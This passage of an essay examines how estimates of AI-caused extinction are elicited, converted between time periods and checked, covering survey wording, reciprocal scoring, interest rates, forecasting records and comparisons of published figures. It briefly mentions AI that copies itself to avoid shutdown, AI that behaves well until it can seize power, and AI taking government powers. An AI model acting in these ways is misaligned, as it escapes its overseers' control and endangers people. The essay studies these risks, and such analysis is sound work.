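The follow-up tested the odds format and the examples together, so it can't show which had the larger effect. Readers suggested repeating it with the same examples written as percentages, or with odds for more common events, such as rolling a five on a die or dying in a car accident. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the topics and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a thousandth of the effect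 on the graduates would change an estimate several hundredfold.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant something tiny. Someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. Many others answered 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they also meant a tiny number. If exposure to other rare risks made people lower their estimates, those who had thought most about advanced AI should have given the lowest figures, but they gave similar or somewhat higher ones.

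### Why short periods suffer most

AI Impacts' defense works for a question whose typical answer is 5%. It works much less well for a question about the next year or two, where many people may actually believe the probability is well below 1%. Someone who thinks in whole numbers must then choose between 0%, which sounds like a guarantee, and 1%, which may be a hundred times too high. In the institute's survey of graduates, the median estimate for extinction by nuclear war was 1% both by 2030 and by 2050, perhaps because 1% was the smallest number most people considered.

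Rounding by about one percentage point distorts a small estimate much more than a large one. Writing 6% instead of 5% for the century raises the estimate by a fifth, while writing 1% instead of 0.1% for the coming year multiplies it by ten.

Asking the question can also change the answer. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Morris (2023) explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once they are asked to think about it. A forecaster who hasn't thought about doom in 2027 may be treating it as impossible, and may still say 1% when asked.

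Whether forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001% matters for policy because some supporters of strict precaution argue that if they can't, governments should treat the lower figure as the higher one. Stan Pinsent, a reader of the post, replied that people probably err mostly in one direction. They seldom think about chances as small as 0.000001%, so they are more likely to write 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse. If so, published estimates for very short periods are more often too high than too low. However, the graduates' answers suggest that asking for odds can push estimates too low.

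### Better ways to ask

The simplest improvement is to ask each person about several periods at once, since people can then see when their answers conflict. However, this can't show whether they would have noticed the period if they had seen only one. A survey that also gave random groups a single period each, such as 10, 30 or 100 years, could measure how much people take the period into account.

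People also seem to estimate probabilities better when they compare events. Budescu, Mandel and Himmelstein (2019) describe research that supports deriving probabilities from judgments of how many times as likely one event is as another. A forecaster could judge how many times as likely doom is by 2100 as by 2050, and then estimate only one of the two probabilities directly.

Budescu and colleagues also point to benefits from adjusting each person's answers until they are consistent, and from giving more weight to people whose answers needed little adjustment. Suppose someone gives a 4% chance of doom before 2050, 6% for 2050 to 2100, and 7% for the whole time until 2100. The first two add up to 10%, which is 3 points more than the stated total. Lowering each of them by one point and raising the total by one gives 3%, 5% and 8%, which are consistent. Consistency doesn't prove accuracy, though,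 because someone who answers 0% to everything is also consistent.

For very small risks, Morris suggests asking whether doom is more or less likely than a familiar danger, such as a lightning strike. Comparisons may not be enough, because in experiments on other unlikely hazards, people gave very different estimates depending on whether they filled in "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", and seeing comparison risks didn't reduce the difference. The choice of comparisons can also raise or lower people's answers, so researchers would have to try more than one set.

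Finer scales should help too. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) list scales with more distinctions as one way to improve geopolitical forecasts. A scale for doom in the next year needs to go far below 1%. Pinsent suggests that people first choose between ranges such as "1 in 10 to 1 in 100" and "1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000", and then narrow down their answer.

He also suggests telling people what their answers imply and letting them change their minds. If someone gives 4% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, an interviewer could point out that this puts four fifths of the risk in the first few years. A person who expects superintelligence in 2028 might say that this is what they mean, while someone who had barely looked at the dates would probably want to change one of the numbers.

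## Checking forecasts that take decades to resolve

A set of forecasts can be consistent and still be wrong. Researchers normally check accuracy by waiting for the outcomes and scoring the forecasts against them. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't.

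Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to help people decide whom to trust now. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, because people can score them only if humanity survives. The lowest estimates will therefore score best whenever anyone checks, however great the danger was.

Reaching the end of 2030 without an AI catastrophe would provide little evidence about which forecasters are right. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01%. Someone who began with even odds on which group was right would then give the superforecasters only a 50.1% chance of being right (0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.9965)).

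Paying forecasters for accuracy can make their forecasts worse. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who wants to know how likely the firm is to go bankrupt this quarter and who pays for accurate answers when the quarter ends. If the firm goes bankrupt, it can't pay anyone, so forecasters earn the most by answering zero, whatever the real risk. Forecasts of a global catastrophe have the same problem. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes that give some kind of answer sooner.

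### Paying people to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and paying each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median forecast. If you expect the other team to work hard and answer honestly, your best guess at their answer is your own best guess at the truth.

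They tested a version of this in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people ten questions about things like COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of the month. One group competed for $100 prizes for coming closest to the real outcomes, and another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A third group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The first two groups had almost the same median error scores, −0.53 and −0.52, and both beat the third group's −0.34 (lower is better). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting the outcomes.

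Lehmann points out that this wasn't quite a test of the method, which is meant to have two similar groups predict each other. The participants were predicting a panel they had reason to think was better than they were. The questions also resolved in less than four weeks.

The method can fail if forecasters find an easier way to agree than making careful estimates. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, find 100 million with a quick search, or reach 500 million after serious work. If the prize depends only on giving the same answer, three zeros win the same prize as three careful estimates. But if two of the forecasters know that the third always does the work, they have to do it too in order to match the third's answer.

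Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using private knowledge. Someone who has read an important paper that the other team hasn't seen will earn more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding the paper, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). But one person who finds it won't change the team's median forecast without convincing many teammates. And if both teams underestimate AI for the same reasons, reciprocal scoring still rewards them for agreeing.

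In the 2022 tournament, participants gave forecasts for dates after 2030 and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Hadshar reports the median forecasts of the 20% of each group who best predicted the others' answers. The figures in parentheses are for the whole group.

| Best at predicting others | AI causes | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 superforecasters | Catastrophe | 0.001% (0.01%) | 0.46% (0.73%) | 1.82% (2.13%) |
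| 5 AI experts | Catastrophe | 0.03% (0.35%) | 0.5% (5%) | 3% (12%) |
| 16 superforecasters | Extinction | 0.0001% (0.0001%) | 0.002% (0.03%) | 0.088% (0.38%) |
| 5 AI experts | Extinction | 0.0003% (0.02%) | 0.08% (1.1%) | 0.24% (3%) |

The best predictors gave lower risks in almost every case, and the five AI experts put extinction by 2100 at less than a tenth of their group's figure. If skill at predicting people is correlated with skill at predicting the world, this is a reason to prefer the low estimates. There is some evidence of this correlation for short-range questions, but little for long-range ones.

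The result also has a simpler explanation. Superforecasters did better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with a low estimate would find it easier to guess the superforecasters' low median. An expert who understood AI perfectly and gave 20% could therefore have scored badly. Five people are too few to outweigh these doubts.

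Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business. In one experiment with a related method, participants soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, while those paid a flat fee answered more honestly.

### Questions that resolve sooner

Another approach is to look for an event observable by 2030 that should change people's forecasts for 2100. The skeptics and concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration spent much of their eight weeks on this. One of their best questions was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, learning the answer should close about 5% of the gap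 between the forecasts of a typical pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

The value of such a question to one person depends on how likely each answer is and how far it would move their estimate. Suppose Nora puts doom by 2100 at 10% and thinks there is a 20% chance that METR will find such a system by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 30% if METR found one and fall to 5% if it didn't. It would therefore move by an average of 8 points, since it has a 20% chance of moving by 20 points and an 80% chance of moving by 5. If an oracle told her whether doom was coming, her estimate would move by an average of 18 points, with a 10% chance of moving by 90 points and a 90% chance of moving by 10. So the METR question is worth 8/18, or 44%, as much to her as the oracle's answer.

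Real questions do much worse. If Nora gave the finding only a 2% chance, and it would still take her to 30%, the average change would be 0.8 points, or about 4% of the maximum. A shocking event that she thinks will almost certainly not happen has little value as a question. (Other ways of measuring a change give more weight to a move from 0.1% to 1% than to one from 50% to 51%.)

Bringing two people's estimates closer together is harder than informing one person. If they agree on how likely each answer is, the gap between them can't shrink on average, because neither expects their own estimate to rise or fall on average. The gap can shrink on average if they disagree about how likely a finding is. For example, a concerned person who puts the chance of AI doom at 20% might give the finding a 60% chance, and move to 28% if it came and 8% if it didn't. A skeptic at 0.1% might give it a 10% chance,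 and move to 0.5% if it came and 0.06% if it didn't. The finding would widen the gap from about 20 percentage points to 27.5, and its absence would narrow the gap to about 8. An observer who gives the finding a 35% chance should expect a gap of about 15 points, while the concerned person should expect it to stay near 20.

Therefore, nothing the participants expected to learn by 2030 can settle most of their disagreement about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that this may be unavoidable, since two groups who could resolve a dispute with one question would already disagree less. The questions most valuable to the concerned participants were mostly about alignment, while the skeptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop more lethal technologies and whether AI would seek power in harmful ways. Questions about near-term economic effects, which people often argue about,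 had little value for either group.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* to find better questions. Each person estimated the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, then named an event, at least 10% likely, that would change the estimate a lot. They could then name a further event that would matter if the first one happened. The answers form a tree in which each branch is a possible course of events and ends in its own risk estimate.

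The interviews led to 75 questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much the answers would change their minds. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. But the most informative question, which covers the period to 2050, had only 6.3% of the maximum value, and the next had 3.6%. The sample was tiny, and the superforecasters had to judge small conditional probabilities very quickly.

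### Smaller harms as a guide to larger ones

Both top questions are about harms smaller than doom. The most informative is whether AI will cause large-scale deaths that people fail to respond to effectively. The second most informative is whether AI systems will take over some of a government's power by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year, or by stopping at least 5% of its adults from voting in a national election.

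Because smaller disasters are more common, people can count them and estimate how much rarer disasters become as they get larger, as seismologists do with earthquakes. But the estimate has to extend far beyond the disasters on record. Going from 50 deaths to 800 million takes a little more than seven tenfold steps. If each step makes disasters three times rarer, about one in 2,700 of the disasters that kill at least 50 people will kill at least 800 million. If each step makes them five times rarer, it is about one in 108,000. With 30 disasters on record, the first pattern predicts ten that kill at least 500 people and the second predicts six, so it would be hard to tell from the record which pattern is right.

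This method also assumes that large disasters have the same causes as small ones. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since attacks on a hospital and on a national power grid may use similar tools. It is much less plausible for a takeover by an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Such a system would cause no smaller disasters first, so their absence would be weak evidence that a takeover is unlikely.

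Small disasters can also change the risk of large ones. If a failure kills a thousand people and governments respond with strict rules, the danger may be lower than before. The LEAP panelists disagreed about whether people would respond this way, so the same accident could reasonably make one of them more worried and another less. Forecasters would learn more from the accident if they also asked what governments did in the following year.

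### Betting on the end of the world

An ordinary bet on doom has the same flaw as the bankruptcy forecast. A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless because nobody can collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives until 2050 doesn't help either, because its owner gets the dollar in every future where money is useful. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 50% might therefore pay as much for it as someone who puts it at zero, and the price would mostly depend on interest rates.

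In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would wipe out humanity. Caplan, the optimist, paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if he turned out to be right. If AI hasn't wiped humans off the surface of the Earth by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky has to pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

The bet is also a thirteen-year loan, so its odds don't imply that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom by 2030 at 50%. Doubling the money in that time means paying about 5.5% interest a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could have invested his $100 at 2% a year above inflation, it would have grown to $129, and he would have broken even on the bet with a 35% chance of doom (0.65 × $200 is about $129). Someone with high-interest credit-card debt could have taken the same bet and come out ahead without believing in doom. Yudkowsky also joked that he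 was making use of Caplan's habit of winning bets, which is another reason not to read the terms as his p(doom).

Trust is a problem for larger bets of this kind. A person who expects doom wants the money in order to spend it, so a person who expects survival may worry about being repaid in 2030. Collateral would address that worry, but the pessimist couldn't spend money held as collateral and so would have no reason to bet.

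### What interest rates can show

Financial markets offer a much larger version of the same trade, since anyone who borrows for thirty years gets money now and repays it only if the world is still here. In the 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates should therefore rise if investors expect doom. They should also rise if investors expect an AI boom, because people who are about to become rich have less reason to save. In a simple economic model, the interest rate after inflation is

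r = ρ + h + θg

Here ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If impatience is 0.5%, growth is 1.5%, θ is 1 and there is no extinction risk, the rate is 2%. A 10% risk of extinction per decade, about 1% a year, would raise it to 3%. Growth of 10% a year with no extinction risk would instead raise it to 10.5%.

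Long-term interest rates were only about 1.5% after inflation when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote. From this they concluded that investors expected neither doom nor explosive growth within thirty years. They also found that rates have tended to be higher where people expected faster growth, as the model predicts.

Low interest rates are much better evidence against high estimates than against low ones. If a takeover meant death and investors shared Christiano's view that there is a 50% chance of one within three years, three-year rates would be more than 20 percentage points higher. But a 2% chance of extinction by 2050 would add less than 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from the effects of inflation worries or government borrowing. A rise in rates would also be ambiguous, because expecting either extinction or an economic boom would raise them.

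Critics can reply that investors may be wrong and that traders have little reason to correct them. A trader who correctly expects doom profits from betting on higher interest rates only if other investors come to share that view before doom arrives. Chow and his coauthors answer that such a trader could also borrow cheaply and spend the money now. But banks limit how much people can borrow, and someone who is only 20% sure of doom may not think a few years of extra spending is worth the debt.

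The model's prediction about a boom is open to doubt too. If people expect AI to grow the economy but take their jobs, they may save more, which would push interest rates down. Rates are therefore decent evidence that most investors weren't acting on a high chance of doom in 2023, but much weaker evidence that those investors were right.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Past forecasts might show how far ahead people can predict, but surprisingly few are usable. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Its results were hard to learn from. Many old forecasts were too vague to score, and others were precise but depended on figures that were reliably published at the time and may no longer exist.

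Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. After the last deadline passed in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

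Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than everyone else on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They even beat a formula that was given the actual rate at which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. On borders, the specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092). Everyone's errors grew with the forecast horizon, two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

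Some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But Tetlock chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and AI changes quickly. Participants also had to answer in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero, so Tetlock's study can't show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

Its questions about nuclear war are closer to the problem of AI doom. The specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. But they gave 40% within 100 years and the others gave 42%. The 25-year scores therefore don't help in choosing between the two groups' forecasts for 2097, which are nearly the same.

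A single war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score for cataclysms, which is −ln(f) if an event given probability f happens. When a disaster occurs, a forecaster who gave it 10% has a Brier score of 0.81, and one who gave it 0.01% has 0.9998, which isn't much worse. Their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 9.2. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a strong reason not to dismiss a disaster that people would survive, but it can't deter them from dismissing extinction, because nobody would be left to score them.

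### What people got wrong about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with the outcomes. These were the average probabilities each group had given to the results AI actually achieved on four measures of progress.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
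| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology. They expected far more progress than there was in making cheap hydrogen and removing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical member of either group did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, but the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than most individuals.

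In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, did a similar exercise in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

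Todd himself predicted faster progress than most, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 94% by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2054. AI helped solve one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

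Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Their errors were mainly about what AI can do and how much money AI companies would make. The difference matters for estimates of doom because the skeptics' low estimates for this century depended on a long delay between AI becoming capable and AI changing the rest of the world.

### Can AI do the forecasting?

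AI systems are now about as good as superforecasters on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy on its test. The best came from the company Cassi AI. In a separate contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier the professionals had won by 20 points.

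Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to compare new AI systems with an estimate of how those people would do now. The institute acknowledges this weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

Part of the test may also be easier than it looks, because forecasters are given the current market price for questions that come from prediction markets. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that none of the forecasters tested, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. Copying the price would have worked about as well as the best of their forecasts.

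The forecast horizon of the questions matters more for p(doom) than either objection. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. For any forecaster, skill at predicting next month's oil price is weak evidence of skill at predicting as far ahead as 2100, so parity adds little support to AIRO's long-range figures.

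Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found in tests that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions. The chance of doom if AGI arrives by 2040 is one such question.

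### What the misses imply for 2030 and 2100

A forecaster who underestimated AI progress probably gave too low a risk for 2030. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. If the right figure was 20%, and all the risk of an AI catastrophe by then comes from AGI, their 0.01% estimate of that risk should have been twenty times as high, or 0.2%.

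Underestimating how soon powerful AI will arrive has much less effect on forecasts for 2100 than on forecasts for earlier dates. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100. Raising that to 100% would increase their estimated probability of an existential catastrophe only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. Their estimate is low mostly because they are optimistic about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

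The misses may still bear on that indirectly. If powerful AI arrives decades early, people have less time to prepare, and more of the century is left in which something can go wrong. A person who misjudged what AI could do in 2025 may also be misjudging how much damage it could do to an army or a power grid. Someone who expected slow progress and little danger because they thought of AI as a clumsy pattern-matcher should now doubt both conclusions. The misses are weaker evidence against a forecast of little danger that assumed governments would keep control of the chips and factories.

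The experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, and they also gave higher estimates of the risk. They assigned each of the four results in the table about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the evidence would favor the experts by about 65 to 1 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). But all four depend on how fast AI improved, so they are closer to one observation than to four, and the real ratio may be nearer 4 to 1. This ratio applies to the experts' views on AI progress, and it supports their views on danger only to the extent that the two are correlated.

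The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between individual participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. But the accuracy score combined AI with subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, and someone who forecasts those well can still forecast AI badly. A score based on AI alone would be more relevant, but also very noisy because so few questions have resolved.

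Many more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, as do most from the adversarial collaboration. Further AI benchmarks would mostly repeat what people already know about the speed of progress. The answers most relevant to 2100 will be about the behavior of capable systems and whether people manage to control them, such as whether METR finds AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

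## How to compare two estimates with different dates

Nobody will be able to score most of these forecasts for decades, so for now readers can only compare them with one another. Before comparing two estimates, readers can write down the outcome, cause and period each one covers, any conditions attached to it, the date it was made and who made it.

The next step is to look for a logical bound. Extending the period or broadening the outcome can't lower the probability, provided nothing else about the question gets narrower, and this holds however the yearly risk changes.

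Converting an estimate to a different period requires an assumption about yearly risk, which should appear next to the result. Since nobody knows which assumption is right, it is better to try several and report a range.

### Hubinger and the safety leaders

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The table compares their estimates with Hubinger's and the LEAP experts'.

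| | Hubinger | Safety leaders | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | More than 10% | 25% (median) | 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 (medians) |
| Outcome | Everybody dies | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years |
| Cause | AI | Any | AI |
| Period | To September 2036 | To the end of 2099 | To the end of 2050 or 2100 |
| Conditions | None stated | None stated | None stated |
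| Date of forecast | September 8, 2026 | February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
| Forecasters | One researcher at Anthropic | 59 summit attendees | Experts on a standing panel |

Even a filled-in table may not show exactly which outcomes an estimate covers. GDN Online notes that Hubinger didn't specify how AI would wipe people out, so his estimate may or may not include a plague that terrorists design using AI. The safety leaders also disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

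If AI kills everybody by September 2036, humanity will have gone extinct before 2100. Anyone who shares Hubinger's view must therefore give an answer above 10% to the survey question. The median answer was 25%, so one person could hold both views without contradiction.

How much risk that person sees after 2036 depends on what "more than 10%" means. Suppose that it means 10% and that nothing else in the decade could cause extinction or disempowerment. The remaining 15 percentage points fall in the 90% of futures in which neither has happened by September 2036, so the risk from then until 2100 is 0.15 / 0.90 = 16.7%. If "more than 10%" means 20%, only 5 points remain, and the later risk is 0.05 / 0.80 = 6.3%.

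| Risk by September 2036 | Average yearly risk until then | Risk from then to 2100 | Average yearly risk from then to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05% | 16.7% | 0.29% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 6.3% | 0.10% |

Someone who raises their estimate of AI doom within the next ten years from 10% to 20%, but keeps their estimate of doom by 2100 at 25%, has become more worried about the next ten years and much less worried about the years after them. A ten-year estimate of 30% would contradict the 25%, because doom within ten years is also doom by 2100.

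The later risks in the table are upper limits, because extinction from other causes, or a takeover that people survive, could also happen before 2036. If these add 5 percentage points to the 10%, the risk after 2036 falls from 16.7% to 11.8%.

Estimating the next decade from the survey's 25% is harder. With a constant yearly risk, 25% by 2100 becomes about 4% over ten years, which makes Hubinger look more than twice as worried as the safety leaders. But a constant risk is a poor assumption for this group. Their median answers gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. (They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.)

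Suppose someone with roughly those dates gives AGI a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2031, 60% by 2036 and 95% by 2100, and thinks that all the danger comes from AGI and is the same whenever it arrives. If catastrophe follows at once, 60/95 of their 25% risk, or about 16%, falls before the end of Hubinger's decade. With a five-year lag, the figure is about 9%. Including the estimate that assumes constant risk, the range is 4% to 16%, and a lag of more than ten years would bring the lower end close to zero. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether its typical respondent is more or less worried about the next decade than Hubinger.

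Some respondents clearly disagree with Hubinger. The lowest answer in the survey was 5%, which is too low for anyone who accepts his estimate. Another respondent saw a significant chance of disempowerment but put the chance of extinction below 10%. That extinction estimate covers a longer period than Hubinger's and includes every cause, so this respondent must also reject his estimate, however high their survey answer was.

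A commenter on the results put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, much higher than Hubinger's figure, but mostly agreed with an estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that eventually leads to extinction, slightly less than Hubinger's figure. The chance of extinction within the decade would be lower still, because the 25% covers the three centuries after a takeover.

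### Why neither figure converts into the panel's

The LEAP experts' 5% and the safety leaders' 25% both run to about 2100, but they don't show that the leaders are five times as worried, because each estimate covers outcomes that the other excludes. The leaders' estimate includes a takeover in which nobody dies, while the experts' includes a plague designed by AI that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild. To convert the 25% to the experts' outcome, you would need two figures that the organizers didn't ask for: how much of the 25% involves mass death caused by AI, and how likely the leaders think a disaster is that kills a tenth of humanity but lets the rest recover.

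The two groups also drew different kinds of people. Most of the summit's attendees had already decided to devote their careers to existential risk. Some readers of the results complained that the organizers had mainly invited people from one cluster of the field, so the 25% may not even represent AI safety researchers in general.

Hubinger's figure gives only a lower bound on his probability for the outcome the panel forecast. As in the earlier comparison with the AI forecasters, he must put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 above 10%, assuming that extinction would take no more than five years. He might put it at 11% or at 40%, depending on how likely he thinks smaller disasters are and how much danger he sees after 2036. The panel's median for 2050 is 2%, so there is a real disagreement, and we can see it without assuming anything about yearly risk.

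### How dates and outcomes get lost

These comparisons require accurate quotations, but people often change an estimate's date or outcome when they repeat it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate of 10% "within the next decade", but a few lines later describes it as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". At a constant yearly risk, 10% over the decade means only 4.4% by the end of 2030. The chance by then would be even lower if the risk grows over the decade, as Hubinger seems to expect. Someone who converted "10% by 2030" to a ten-year estimate, assuming constant risk, would get 22%.

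Estimates with different dates are easy to conflate. Hubinger was answering a post in which Jacob Coxon had written that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) introduced all three posts as a warning about "this decade".

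Gizmodo's *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (2026) reports that Hubinger once gave a much higher figure, around 80% for existential risk from AI, but doesn't give its date or the period it covered. The difference doesn't show that he has become less worried, because he could believe both figures today. Existential risk includes futures in which people survive but aren't in control, and if the 80% estimate had no deadline, it also covers everything after 2036.

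The meaning of Dario Amodei's 25% estimate changed more as it was reported. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), an interviewer asked him for his p(doom) at a conference in September 2025. He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". He mentioned neither extinction nor a date. Axios defined p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, which made it natural to read the 25% as the chance of that outcome. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted the estimate more broadly, including badly misused AI and threats to "societal systems".

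The Forecasting Research Institute, citing the Axios report, describes the 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The report's definition of p(doom) partly supports interpreting the figure as a chance of extinction, but the report gives no period for it.

Amodei's two figures add up to 100%, with no separate share for futures that are merely disappointing. Some of his 25% may therefore cover outcomes much milder than extinction, such as a long economic crisis. His answer implies only that he put extinction at no more than 25%, over whatever period he had in mind. Even that assumes he meant the split literally, and people speaking on stage often don't mean such figures literally.

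### Should anyone use these numbers?

Some critics want people to stop quoting p(doom). Shendruk calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". Airlines have a century of crash data, but nobody has data on extinctions caused by AI, and she thinks averaging many hunches only produces another hunch. She also thinks the numbers distract people from harm AI already does, such as deepfake scams.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) is more concerned that people will trust an estimate because of who gave it. When the head of alignment science at a leading company says 10%, most non-technical people assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

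Harford asks what the forecasts are for. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but hadn't seriously considered whether it would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even with a perfect forecast, they wouldn't have known what to build. He doubts that trading p(doom) estimates is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI.

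Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object only to using these estimates in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that a government that restricts AI burdens people and owes them a justification. It could justify a policy on asteroids by citing thousands of small impacts and the physics that connects them to large ones, but for AI it has neither a comparable record nor a theory.

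They add that a forecaster's good record on other questions can't fill the gap. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. A person who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

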